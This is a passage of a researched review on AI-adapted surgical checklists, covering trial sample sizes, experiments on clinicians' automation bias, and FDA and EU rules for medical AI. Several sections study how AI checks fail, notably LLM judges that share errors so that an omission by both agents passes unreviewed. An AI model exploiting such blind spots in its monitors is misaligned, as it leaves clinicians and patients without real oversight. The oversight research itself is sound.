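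A test on past records is inexpensive and can include rare dangers, but it scores the tool against records that may be wrong. If nobody documented that a patient was hard to intubate, a tool that fails to predict it is scored as correct. A silent deployment uses records as they look on the day, with missing letters and late blood tests. When Ke and colleagues ran PEACH this way in 2024, they found that a protocol named only one drug in its class, a problem that tests on tidy invented cases might have missed.

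Of these designs, only simulation lets researchers control the mistake. The 2017 TraceBook study was a simulation, but its published results come from a checklist that worked as intended. To study omissions, researchers could give every team a simulated patient with a scar from neck radiotherapy and leave the airway question off half the teams' checklists. If 90% of teams with the question noticed the problem and 75% of those without it did, about 100 teams in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

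Some simulations include no clinicians. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes one in which a language model, supplied with the guideline, recommended antibiotics for 20 simulated operations. Two recommendations carried a significant risk, including a failure to repeat a dose. The experiment shows a kind of mistake the model can make, but not whether an anesthetist would catch it. With only 20 cases, the true error rate could be from about 1% to 32%.

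A randomized trial measures the net effect of an adaptive checklist. Suppose the checklist prevents 40 complications by showing useful warnings and causes 15 by hiding questions. The trial would find 25 fewer complications, but the hospital could not tell from this result that keeping those questions on the list would prevent 15 more. A hospital needs the trial to decide whether to use the tool and the simulation to find out what to repair.

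### How many patients would a trial need?

A trial of an adaptive surgical checklist would have to be very large, because hospitals already have a fixed list and the adaptive one can only improve on it. Suppose 11% of patients have a major complication with the fixed list, the rate in the eight-hospital WHO study before the checklist arrived, and the adaptive list lowers this to 10%. The number of patients needed in each group is

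*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two complication rates. The 1.96 comes from accepting a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 comes from wanting an 80% chance of finding a real one.

The first factor is 2.8², or 7.84. The terms in the square brackets are 0.11 × 0.89 = 0.0979 and 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.0900, which add up to 0.1879. The difference between the rates is 0.01, and its square is 0.0001. So *n* is 7.84 × 0.1879 / 0.0001, or about 14,700 patients in each group.

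| Complication rate with the fixed list | Rate with the adaptive list | Patients needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 7% | 800 |
| 11% | 10% | 14,700 |
| 3.86% | 3.51% | 45,000 |

The top row uses the same fall in complications as the eight-hospital study, which was large enough to detect with a few thousand patients. The middle and bottom rows both use a relative fall of one-eleventh, but the bottom row starts from Ontario's lower complication rate. A trial at hospitals with so few complications would need three times as many patients as one in the middle row to detect that fall.

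These figures assume that researchers assign patients to the two lists one at a time. That would be awkward, because a team that used the adaptive list in the morning might remember its questions in the afternoon. Researchers would more likely assign whole hospitals. But patients at one hospital share surgeons, equipment and habits, so their outcomes tend to be alike, and each extra patient from the same hospital adds less information. The sample then has to grow by a factor of

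1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of patients per hospital. The intracluster correlation, ρ, measures how alike their outcomes are, from 0 for no more alike than those of strangers to 1 for identical.

James and colleagues assumed a correlation of 0.010 when they planned their trial on surgical units, and they observed 0.013. With 500 patients per hospital, even a correlation of 0.010 multiplies the required sample by almost six. The trial would need about 88,000 patients from 176 hospitals in each group. At 0.013, it would need about 110,000 patients from 221 hospitals in each group.

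However many patients each hospital enrolls, a trial would need at least *n*ρ hospitals per group, which is about 147 at a correlation of 0.010. CHECKLIST-ICU had 59 units in each group. The correlation for surgical complications could be higher or lower than the one for worsening kidney injury, so these estimates are rough.

Researchers can reduce the burden by having each hospital use both lists. In the Alberta trial, every unit began with usual care and switched to the program on a random date, a design called a stepped wedge. Each unit can then be compared with itself, although the analysis has to separate the program's effect from changes over time. TECTONICS, the control tower trial, reassigned each operating room every day, but this makes it easier for clinicians to carry lessons from one group to the other.

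### Errors too rare to count

Operating on the wrong side or part of the body is the mistake people most expect a surgical checklist to prevent, but it is far too rare to be a trial's main outcome. To have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of any rare event, a trial needs about 70 cases, some 47 in one group and 23 or 24 in the other. If wrong-site surgery happened once in every 100,000 operations, a rate chosen for illustration, the trial would need to include about 9.4 million operations.

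There would most likely be no wrong-site surgeries in a trial with 14,700 patients in each group, whichever checklist was better. Zero cases among 14,700 patients is still compatible with a true rate of about one in 4,900, which would be disastrous for a hospital.

Researchers therefore need a substitute that happens more often. A tick in the record is a poor one because staff often tick items that nobody has said aloud, as Møller and colleagues found in Copenhagen. Ticks are even less useful with an adaptive list, because the software influences the number of items and, in some systems, the ticks themselves.

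For wrong-site surgery, a better measure is how often the team says the patient's name, the procedure and the site aloud before the incision. A reviewer who does not know which checklist the team is using would judge this from video. Researchers could also plant a mismatch in a simulation, such as a consent form for the left knee and a scan of the right, and count how many teams stop. Reports of near misses in real operations are harder to interpret, because if they rise after a new checklist arrives, the team may be making more mistakes or catching more of them.

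Other errors leave evidence outside the checklist. An auditor can use pharmacy and anesthesia records to check whether a patient stopped empagliflozin three days before surgery, or received the antibiotic in the hour before the incision. For a difficult airway, the auditor can compare the equipment in the room with what the anesthetist needed. These measures should cover every patient, including those for whom the software dropped the question, because they are the ones adaptation puts at risk.

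A substitute measure is easiest to defend when earlier research has linked it to harm and the trial also measures some of that harm. *Effect of Clinical Decision Support With Audit and Feedback* (2022), a cardiology trial in Alberta, met both conditions. It tested computerized advice for 34 cardiologists on how much dye and fluid to give during heart artery procedures, along with training and feedback on their own results. The share of procedures with too much dye fell from 51.7% to 38.1%, and kidney injury fell from 8.6% to 7.2% (odds ratio 0.72, confidence interval 0.56 to 0.93). The trial cannot separate the software's effect from that of the training and feedback. But it included patients with a predicted risk of kidney injury above 5%, gave their doctors something specific to do, and measured an injury common enough for 7,820 procedures to show a difference.

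## Which forms of human oversight catch the tool's mistakes?

A hospital that wants to use an adaptive checklist has to decide how staff should check it without waiting for a trial with tens of thousands of patients. Telling clinicians to review the list is not enough, since even physicians with 20 hours of AI training followed advice with planted errors. Researchers have tested more specific safeguards, such as putting a warning light beside doubtful advice or having clinicians decide before they see the tool's advice. Nearly all of these experiments used written cases about diagnosis or hospital treatment, and none used a surgical checklist.

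### A traffic light beside the advice

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a warning on 72 physicians trained to use AI. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, which contained planted errors in three cases. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests, along with a numerical rating and a red, orange or green light for each recommendation.

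The group with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the warnings helped only in the three cases with flawed advice, they raised scores by about 15 points in each. In the same team's earlier trial, physicians offered flawed advice scored 14 points lower than those offered sound advice, so the warnings may undo roughly half of the damage. This comparison is rough, because the trials used different language models and some of the 14-point gap probably came from the loss of good advice.

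The trial can't show which part of the warning helped, because the same physicians got both. The parts could even work against each other. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies, including one in which clinicians trusted a tool more after seeing its performance figures. In another, clinicians generally did better when they could see how certain the AI was, but they did worse when it appeared highly certain, as they might when shown a green light.

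According to a copy of the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the average sets the color of the light. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it is 100%, and orange if it is anywhere in between. If the usual accuracy were 90% and the three ratings were 100%, 100% and 75%, the average would be about 92%, and the light would be orange rather than red despite the one low rating.

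### When the raters share a mistake

GPT-5.1 wrote the advice and was also one of the three raters. This overlap matters less for the errors the researchers planted than it would in practice, because the raters may detect an error that none of them would have written. A model's own mistakes are harder for it to detect, and the other two models may make the same ones. If all three have learned that patients should stop empagliflozin one day before surgery, they could approve that dangerous advice.

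Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often LLMs make the same mistakes when judging which of two answers is better. In this non-medical test of 400 answer pairs, three leading models from different companies were right about 92% of the time on average. If their mistakes had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time, but it was right only 93.3% of the time.

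Hossain and colleagues express the overlap as the number of independent judges that would provide as much evidence:

effective number = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ],

where *n* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With three judges and a correlation of 0.56, the effective number is 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4. The same correction reduces the value of enrolling more patients from one hospital in a trial.

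Buying the models from different companies may not help much. Errors were about as strongly correlated between leading models from different companies (0.42) as among three of Google's Gemini models (0.40). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap between models from the same developer, but also more between accurate models than between weak ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that LLMs even share errors with a different kind of automated judge.

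Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to six leading ones, which raised the effective number of independent models from 1.9 to 3.8. The accuracy of the majority vote rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, because the weaker models also made more mistakes of their own.

A person with different information is likely to be a more useful second check on a surgical checklist than another model reading the same record. If the record doesn't mention a patient's neck radiotherapy, an anesthetist can still see the scar, but a second model can't learn about the treatment from that record. A traffic light also rates only the recommendations on the list, so it can't flag an airway question that the software has dropped.

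### Staying silent when unsure

A tool can withhold doubtful advice instead of flagging it, and leave the decision to the clinician. Researchers call this selective prediction. Developers often estimate its benefit by assuming that clinicians who get no prediction will decide as they would without any AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states.

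The clinicians treated written cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease can each cause it, alone or together, and each needs different treatment. Every clinician handled three cases without AI and then six with it. A randomly chosen group saw all of the AI's predictions, including the wrong ones. For the other group, the researchers replaced the wrong predictions with a message that the model was deferring to the clinician. To imitate an imperfect filter, they also withheld some correct predictions, which made up about 11% of those withheld.

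| Decisions about the conditions affected | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment given when the patient did not need it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Treatment not given when the patient needed it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions removed almost all of the extra unnecessary treatment, but it did not help patients who needed treatment and were at risk of not getting it. For them, a message that the AI was withholding its prediction was about as harmful as a wrong prediction that they did not have the condition.

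Jabbour and colleagues can't be certain that all the clinicians in this group fully understood the message, even though everyone had to tick a box before continuing to confirm that the AI's missing prediction could have been positive or negative. They suggest that clinicians may have taken the missing prediction to mean that there was no diagnosis to make. The predictions displayed may also have drawn attention to the other conditions.

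Both explanations apply to a checklist, and probably more strongly. People expect a checklist to show what needs checking, so a missing question looks as if someone decided it wasn't needed. If the invented bowel-surgery patient's list has extra items about her kidneys and her anemia, the team will be thinking about those instead of her airway. The clinicians in the experiment saw a message that a prediction was missing, but a surgical team gets no such message when its list has lost a question.

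The cases without AI always came first in the experiment, so fatigue or practice could explain some of the differences from the first column, but not the differences between the last two. The researchers also used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. A tool in clinical use has to estimate which of its predictions are wrong, so it will show some of the wrong ones.

Clinicians who have used decision support before may be less likely to miss treatment when the AI withholds a prediction. Their rate of failing to treat was 2 percentage points higher in these cases than without AI, compared with 13 points higher for other clinicians. But the experienced group was older and included more physicians, so familiarity with such tools may not be the reason.

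### Deciding before looking

A clinician who has already written down her own answer has something to compare the tool's advice with. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this order against the reverse with 70 American physicians in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026). They set up a version of GPT-4 to analyze a case and list where its analysis agreed and disagreed with the physician's. Some physicians saw the AI's analysis first. The others gave their own answers, pasted them into the system and then decided whether to change them.

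The physicians scored 75% with ordinary resources, 82% when they saw the AI's advice second and 85% when they saw it first. The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance (confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). Jackson and colleagues found one other study of the order, which also favored showing the AI's advice first.

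These results do not settle whether it is safer for physicians to see the AI's answer before or after forming their own. The AI alone scored about 87%, so physicians usually gained by moving toward its answer. Deciding first should help most when the AI's advice is wrong, but Everett and colleagues planted no errors in it. The AI-second group's own first answers also scored 75%, so part of that group's gain could have come from taking a second look at the case.

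Even when physicians decided first, seeing the AI's analysis made some of their answers worse. Their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, or nearly one in five of the cases that changed.

The AI also anchored on the physicians' diagnoses, despite instructions to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them beforehand, compared with 3% when it produced its list first. A hospital could avoid the problem by having the tool finish its analysis before the clinician starts, then hiding the result until she has recorded her own view.

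In 10% of the cases in which the AI came second, it did not display the list of agreements and disagreements. For a checklist, ordinary software could make most of these comparisons more reliably, because it only has to check whether two lists contain the same items.

Cases took 688 seconds each when the AI went second, compared with 631 when it went first. Among physicians who followed the instructions, the difference was about a minute and a half. There is time for that in a preoperative assessment, but it is longer than an entire sign-in should take.

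Clinicians have used similar arrangements with real patients. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) describes two outpatient clinics in Nigeria where health workers drafted care plans before an LLM commented on them. In Kenya, a tool called AI Consult checks clinicians' notes as they type and flags possible mistakes. A trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it, according to ReachMD, a medical education outlet.

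The Kenyan trial covered 9,691 patients at 16 primary care clinics. Reviewers who did not know which clinicians had the tool found more complete notes and better treatment plans in the AI group, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in that group and 2.0% in the other, a difference that was not significant. As in CHECKLIST-ICU, better care in the records did not lead to a detectable improvement in outcomes. Experts also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts and judged more than 90% of them safe and appropriate, but this review could not measure how often the tool failed to raise an alert.

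### Who is responsible for the decision?

If clinicians defer because they feel the software shares the blame, a clear statement of responsibility might make them more careful. Liu and Wu, in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (2026), tested this with 96 physicians in China. The physicians each diagnosed ten cases from the national licensing exam, saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and could then change their own answer. The four groups differed in what they read on screen about responsibility.

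| What physicians were told | Final diagnosis correct | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about responsibility | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| The physician is fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| The physician and the AI's developers are equally responsible | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| A reminder of responsibility when physician and AI disagree | 71.7% | 0.040 |

Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made almost no difference to their accuracy. Telling them that they shared responsibility may have made them less accurate, though this could be due to chance (confidence interval from 19.9 percentage points lower to 0.7 higher). Only the reminder at the moment of disagreement clearly improved accuracy, by 12.5 percentage points (4.3 to 20.7).

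The reminder may not have helped physicians catch the AI's mistakes. Physicians who got it agreed with the AI more and changed their own diagnoses more often than those told nothing. They could have become more accurate by accepting good advice they would otherwise have rejected. Liu and Wu's comparison does not separate cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong.

The gap of 0.040 in the last column is so small that it probably compares each physician's average confidence with her share of correct answers. A physician who is 72% confident about every case and right 72% of the time would have no gap, but she would have no idea which of her answers were wrong.

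Each group had only 24 physicians, who knew what the screen had told them about responsibility. Liu and Wu filed their plan before collecting data but entered the trial in a clinical registry only afterward. They warn that alert fatigue could weaken the reminders over time.

A reminder that appears only when the clinician and the tool disagree can't appear when both make the same mistake. It would suit the question about blood loss, because the surgeon and the software can each give a number, but it would not help with an airway question that the software has dropped unless someone on the team asks about the airway anyway.

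### Explanations and sources

An explanation is supposed to let a clinician judge whether the advice makes sense. Jackson and colleagues found 13 studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Clinicians did better with explanations in five studies, worse in two, and about the same in six.

The average hides a more important difference in how explanations affected clinicians when the AI was wrong. In three studies, explanations did more harm in these cases because they persuaded clinicians to accept the AI's mistakes. In two others, clinicians trusted the AI less after seeing its explanation of wrong advice, as they should. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, another review, found that people relied too heavily on AI particularly when its explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

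Most of this evidence comes from settings unlike a preoperative clinic. Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, 29 used images or video, three used LLMs and only two took place during real patient care. Where researchers compared types of explanation, explanations about the individual patient were more effective than general accounts of how the model worked.

The results may be mixed because clinicians can check some explanations but not others. Suppose a tool warns of a difficult airway and lists the patient's age and weight as the main factors. An anesthetist can confirm both facts without learning whether the prediction is right. If the tool instead links to the six-year-old letter about the patient's intubation, the anesthetist can read what happened. A link can also expose a false warning, for example, if the note about a throat abscess is years old and records that the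 abscess healed.

### An automated check that calls for a person

Clinicians don't have time to compare every AI-written plan with the full record, so some developers have another AI check each plan and send only the doubtful ones to a person. *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for assessing risks before surgery, designed with help from a specialist in anesthesia and critical care.

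The system is made up of agents, each an LLM with its own instructions. A surgeon agent proposes an operation. An anesthetist agent reads the record, lists the main risks and chooses which specialist agents to consult, such as a cardiologist or a kidney specialist. Each specialist agent writes its own list of risks, with exact quotes from the record. An adjudicator agent compares the anesthetist agent's list with each specialist's and gives a score out of 100.

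An average score can hide a dangerous omission, so Clegg and colleagues added fixed safety rules called quality gates. One gate requires the team to delay surgery and correct the patient's potassium if it is 6.0 or higher. If the record contains evidence that a gate applies but the anesthetist agent's list omits it, the list's total score can't exceed 69 and the system flags the case for human review.

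Clegg and colleagues use the example of bleomycin, a chemotherapy drug that staff can easily overlook in a long record. A patient who has had it may develop severe lung scarring if given high levels of oxygen during anesthesia, even years after treatment. Suppose a hospital adds a gate for bleomycin, and the specialist agent's list should contain ten risks. The scores below assume that everything else is perfect.

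| Part of the score | Maximum | Only the anesthetist agent misses bleomycin | Both agents miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the specialist's risks covered | 30 | 27 | 30 |
| Critical items | 30 | 12 | 30 |
| Correct and specific statements | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Order of priorities | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Recommended actions | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 79, reduced to 69 | 100 |

The limit sends the first error to a person for review, even though its score would otherwise be 79, which counts as medium agreement. But if both agents miss the drug, the score is perfect and no one reviews the case. Both agents read the same record and may run on the same model, so this is the kind of error they are most likely to share.

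Clegg and colleagues built the system to examine what evidence would show that it was safe, and they report no error rates. They doubt that the scores are reliable enough, partly because an LLM decides what counts as "factually supported" and may not do the arithmetic it describes. They also had to shorten most of the specialists' instructions because long ones led the agents off task. Reviewers sometimes struggled to match the extracts to the risks they were meant to support, which slowed checking.

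A hospital could find some of the shared errors by having a person read the full record for a random sample of the lists that passed. If 1% of those lists omitted something serious and the reader always noticed, reading 300 records would give a 95% chance of finding at least one omission. At ten minutes per record, that would take 50 hours. A hospital might have the staff time to do this once or twice a year, but not to read every patient's record this way.

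### What this means for a surgical checklist

No published trial appears to have tested the following rules on a surgical checklist. They are inferences from the experiments on other tasks and from the ways adaptive lists fail.

**Software may add checklist items but not remove core ones.** Clinicians tend to take the absence of a warning as reassurance, so the airway question should appear for every patient, whatever the software predicts. In the running example, the tool leaves 8,850 of the 10,000 patients unflagged, and 30 of them have difficult airways. Asking the question for all 8,850 at ten seconds each would take about 25 hours. If the anesthetist examined them all and overlooked 10% of the difficult airways, she would find 27 of the 30. That is about 55 minutes of the team's time for each difficult airway found, a reasonable amount of time to spend to avoid an emergency in which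 the patient can't breathe. Keeping the question on the list doesn't ensure that teams ask it, though. Teams in Copenhagen had it in front of them and usually didn't ask it aloud.

**The number of added items needs a limit.** The WHO sign-in already has seven items, and WHO recommends no more than nine per pause, which leaves room for two. Suppose a patient has none of the risks, and the software considers ten conditional items, each with a specificity of 90%. If the errors are independent, about 7% of such patients will get more than two false items. With 20 conditional items, about 32% will. A hospital can raise the cut-offs for less serious dangers or move those items to the preoperative assessment, where staff have more time to deal with them.

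**The team should give its own answer before seeing the software's.** The surgeon would state the expected blood loss before the screen showed the software's estimate. If the two figures are far apart, the team discusses why; otherwise, the step takes only a few seconds. The software should make its estimate before anyone enters the surgeon's, so that her figure can't influence it. Likewise, the screen should leave the box for blood samples unticked until staff confirm they have taken them.

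**Each added item should show its source and date.** The anesthetist can see what to look for from a single line, such as "Difficult intubation, anesthetist's letter, six years ago". Opening the letter might take her 30 seconds, so two such items would double a one-minute pause. She should read the sources at the assessment and use the line at sign-in as a reminder. Sources can support a warning but are less help in confirming that a danger is absent, because there is usually no document that shows this.

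**The software should list what it left out and why.** The invented patient gets no heart warning because her ejection fraction is 60%. If the screen also showed the scan date, the anesthetist could see whether the result was too old to trust. Reading 18 hidden items aloud at ten seconds each would take three minutes, so this list also belongs in the assessment.

Staff could mistake a list of hidden items for a list of dangers that somebody has ruled out, so its wording matters. The software should separate items it hid because a result was normal from those it hid because the record contained no information, and turn the second kind back into questions for the patient, such as whether she gets motion sick. The list can still include only items that someone has written. If nobody wrote an item about bleomycin, the list can't show that it is missing.

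## What do regulators require, and what do incident reports show?

American law exempts some decision support from medical device regulation if a clinician can check its advice. European law requires the makers of high-risk medical AI to design it so that people can oversee it. Both laws rely on clinicians to catch the software's mistakes, which they often failed to do in experiments. Incident reports give little idea of how often clinicians miss these mistakes in practice, especially when the mistake is a question left off the checklist.

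### The American exemption

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to help diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The 21st Century Cures Act removed some decision support from that category. In FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency explains the four conditions that exempt software must meet:

1. It does not analyze medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing or continuous glucose readings.
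2. It works with medical information, such as test results, notes and guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's judgment without replacing or directing it.
4. It lets the professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that she does not rely mainly on the software.

FDA recommends that makers meet the fourth condition by explaining in plain language what data the software needs and how they developed and tested it. The output should also show when patient data are missing or corrupted. Software for urgent decisions fails this condition because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review its advice.

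FDA bases this rule about urgency on automation bias, which it defines to include errors of both commission and omission. FDA cites a single 2004 conference paper for its claim that the bias increases when people must act urgently. The experiments described earlier give more mixed evidence about workload and time pressure.

### What changed in January 2026

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on January 6, 2026, and issued a minor correction on January 29. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency did not ask for public comment first, which is unusual for changes of this size.

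Under FDA's 2022 guidance, software that gave a single recommendation or a risk score for a disease counted as a device. FDA now says it will not enforce device rules against software that gives one recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. FDA's examples of such software include several risk scores. The software is still legally a device, so FDA could later decide to enforce the rules.

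The agency also accepts less detailed explanations of how an algorithm works and advises makers not to overload clinicians with information. It moved its discussion of automation bias from the third condition to the fourth. Gonzalez and Newberger think the move makes little practical difference, because software for urgent decisions already failed the third condition.

Lawyers disagree about how much the revision loosened the rules. The law firm Covington sees no fundamental deregulatory shift, because many older policies remain (*5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026). Gonzalez and Newberger see a push toward deregulation and warn that risk scores could endanger patients if they aren't properly validated. The change is substantial for preoperative tools, because much of their output is risk scores and single recommendations.

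### A checklist, a score and a plan

TraceBook, CARES-ML and PEACH come from outside the United States, but similar American tools would have to pass FDA's test. The guidance does not discuss surgical checklists, so applying it to them requires interpretation.

A rule-based checklist has the best chance of exemption. FDA's examples of exempt software include programs that match a patient's data to guidelines or warn that a drug conflicts with a disease. The kidney item on the invented bowel-surgery patient's checklist should qualify if the anesthetist can see the rule and the blood tests behind it. A rule can also use the ejection fraction from a heart scan report, but software that measured it from the scan images would be a device.

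An anesthetist has time to review the items at an assessment ten days before surgery, but only about a minute at sign-in. A maker would have trouble arguing that sign-in normally allows for an independent review, even though a planned operation is not an emergency and the team can stop to check.

The test also does not address items that software removes. It covers the basis of recommendations that the software presents, so a checklist that drops the airway question gives clinicians nothing to review. FDA's advice to point out missing data would help if the software expected an airway assessment and found none, but not if a rule treated the lack of a difficult-airway code as evidence of a normal airway, because then no expected data would be missing.

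The closest example to a risk score in the FDA guidance is software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against this software if clinicians review the result and use it for planning. A score like CARES-ML, which estimates the risk of death within 30 days, is similar. FDA would still regulate a tool that predicted death during surgery from near real-time measurements and prompted an immediate response.

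A score must also meet the fourth condition. FDA describes a mammography follow-up tool, trained on 100,000 cases, that fails this condition because clinicians cannot see which inputs it uses, whether its training data suit their patients or which factors most influenced the result. Staff in Singapore complained that they couldn't see what went into CARES-ML. A score used in the United States that gave clinicians as little information would probably fail too.

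The regulatory status of a plan written by an LLM is the least certain. FDA would not enforce device rules against software that drafts a treatment plan for cognitive impairment if a clinician reviews, revises and finalizes the plan. But in another example, FDA keeps oversight of software whose information cannot be traced to well-accepted sources. Ke and colleagues checked 54 of PEACH's answers against the hospital's guidelines and found that half were not in them. A clinician could not review the basis of such an answer unless the tool supplied another source.

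The policy on single recommendations does not ensure that those recommendations are right. For the patient taking empagliflozin, the only appropriate option was to stop the drug three days before surgery, but PEACH recommended stopping it one day before. If FDA does not enforce device rules against a tool like this, it does not check the tool's answers before hospitals start using it.

### Rules for generative AI are still under discussion

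In August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that does not change policy. It proposes judging a tool by how strongly it directs or takes action and by how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA paper does not settle which generative tools count as devices.

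The tests proposed in the FDA's discussion paper address some of the problems with an LLM plan. According to a consultancy's summary, Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), developers might test for automation bias, false confidence and different answers to the same question, and might also try a tool in a silent deployment.

FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the product is monitored more closely afterward. Innolitics favors this because monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Lenz (2026) says in *Regulating a Moving Target* that FDA has been reluctant to do this in the past. For an adaptive checklist, it would be a bad approach unless the monitoring included the questions that the software left out.

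A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with AI but none with generative AI. Innolitics, however, cites a December 2025 clearance for UpDoc, a tool whose LLM works under a clinician's supervision. The accounts may differ because UpDoc's LLM handles the conversation while its decisions follow a fixed protocol. The head of FDA's digital health center has said the goal is formal guidance, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Until that is issued, the January guidance is the main text for deciding whether an LLM plan is exempt.

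### Europe's duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Makers must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system, especially when it gives information or recommendations for human decisions.

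These duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. An amendment to the AI Act delayed their start from August 2, 2027, to August 2, 2028 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026 (National Law Review).

Under the EU AI Act, AI in a medical device is high-risk if European device law requires an outside body to assess the product. Device law generally requires this for software that informs treatment, so a surgical risk model or an LLM that generates plans would probably be high-risk. A checklist that only carries out rules written by people may fall outside the AI Act, although device law could still cover it.

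In the United States, letting clinicians review a tool's reasoning can help its maker avoid device regulation. The European Union requires human oversight of high-risk tools, along with risk management and accuracy, among other duties.

### Is a human reviewer enough?

In the experiments described earlier, neither AI training nor a warning that the software could be wrong reliably protected people from its mistakes. A team at sign-in also has much less time to think than most of those participants did.

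Neither Article 14 nor FDA's exemption requires a maker to measure how often clinicians catch the tool's mistakes. FDA says only that developers may sometimes need to test whether users can review the basis for the tool's advice. Article 14 requires that a person be able to override the system, but an anesthetist who doesn't know that a question is missing has no reason to do so.

Regulators have a reasonable case for relying on professionals. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* explains that a clinician may be better able than a patient to spot a questionable answer and check it against other information. Regulating every reminder as a medical device would also take reviewers' time away from more dangerous products.

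Device review might not fill the gap anyway. The February 2026 Reuters special report *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* found that most AI devices can be sold in the United States without being tested on patients. Makers can instead cite similar devices already on the market, including ones without AI. About 15 of the 40 scientists in an FDA unit that assesses medical AI left in early 2025. The government says it holds AI devices to the same rigorous standards as other products and is still recruiting experts.

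Hospitals and clinicians want more than a promise that someone will review the output. The American Hospital Association argued that existing device rules do not fully account for hallucinations or models that get worse over time, according to the trade magazine 24x7. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should keep their products working well but do not always do so. She said hospitals should also vet the tools, as large academic centers do. Small hospitals may not have the staff to do this.

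Relying on a reviewer makes sense for items she can see and quickly verify. For missing items, a rule barring software from ever removing core questions would protect patients better than a warning about automation bias.

### More reports about TruDi

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Its seller, Acclarent, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to it. TruDi raises a problem similar to that of AI-adapted checklists, because a surgeon working inside the head may be unable to check the position on the screen by eye.

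Reuters found that the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the roughly three years before the change, and of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events afterward. At least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, according to the reports. Two of them had strokes after damage to a major artery.

Reports involving TruDi rose from about three a year to about 25. Reuters does not give the number of operations, so wider use of TruDi could explain the increase. The FDA sometimes receives several reports about one incident, and the reports cannot establish what caused it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is no credible evidence linking TruDi or its AI to any injury.

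The increase is a good reason to investigate TruDi, but it does not show that the AI caused the injuries. The same caution applies to AI devices generally. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports about products on the FDA's list of AI devices. At least 115 of them mentioned software, algorithms or programming, and the rest may have nothing to do with AI.

### Sixty devices and 182 recalls

Recalls are firmer evidence of a fault than unverified reports, because someone has decided that the product needs correcting. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices to FDA's recall database and found 182 recall events involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). Of these events, 109 concerned diagnostic or measurement errors.

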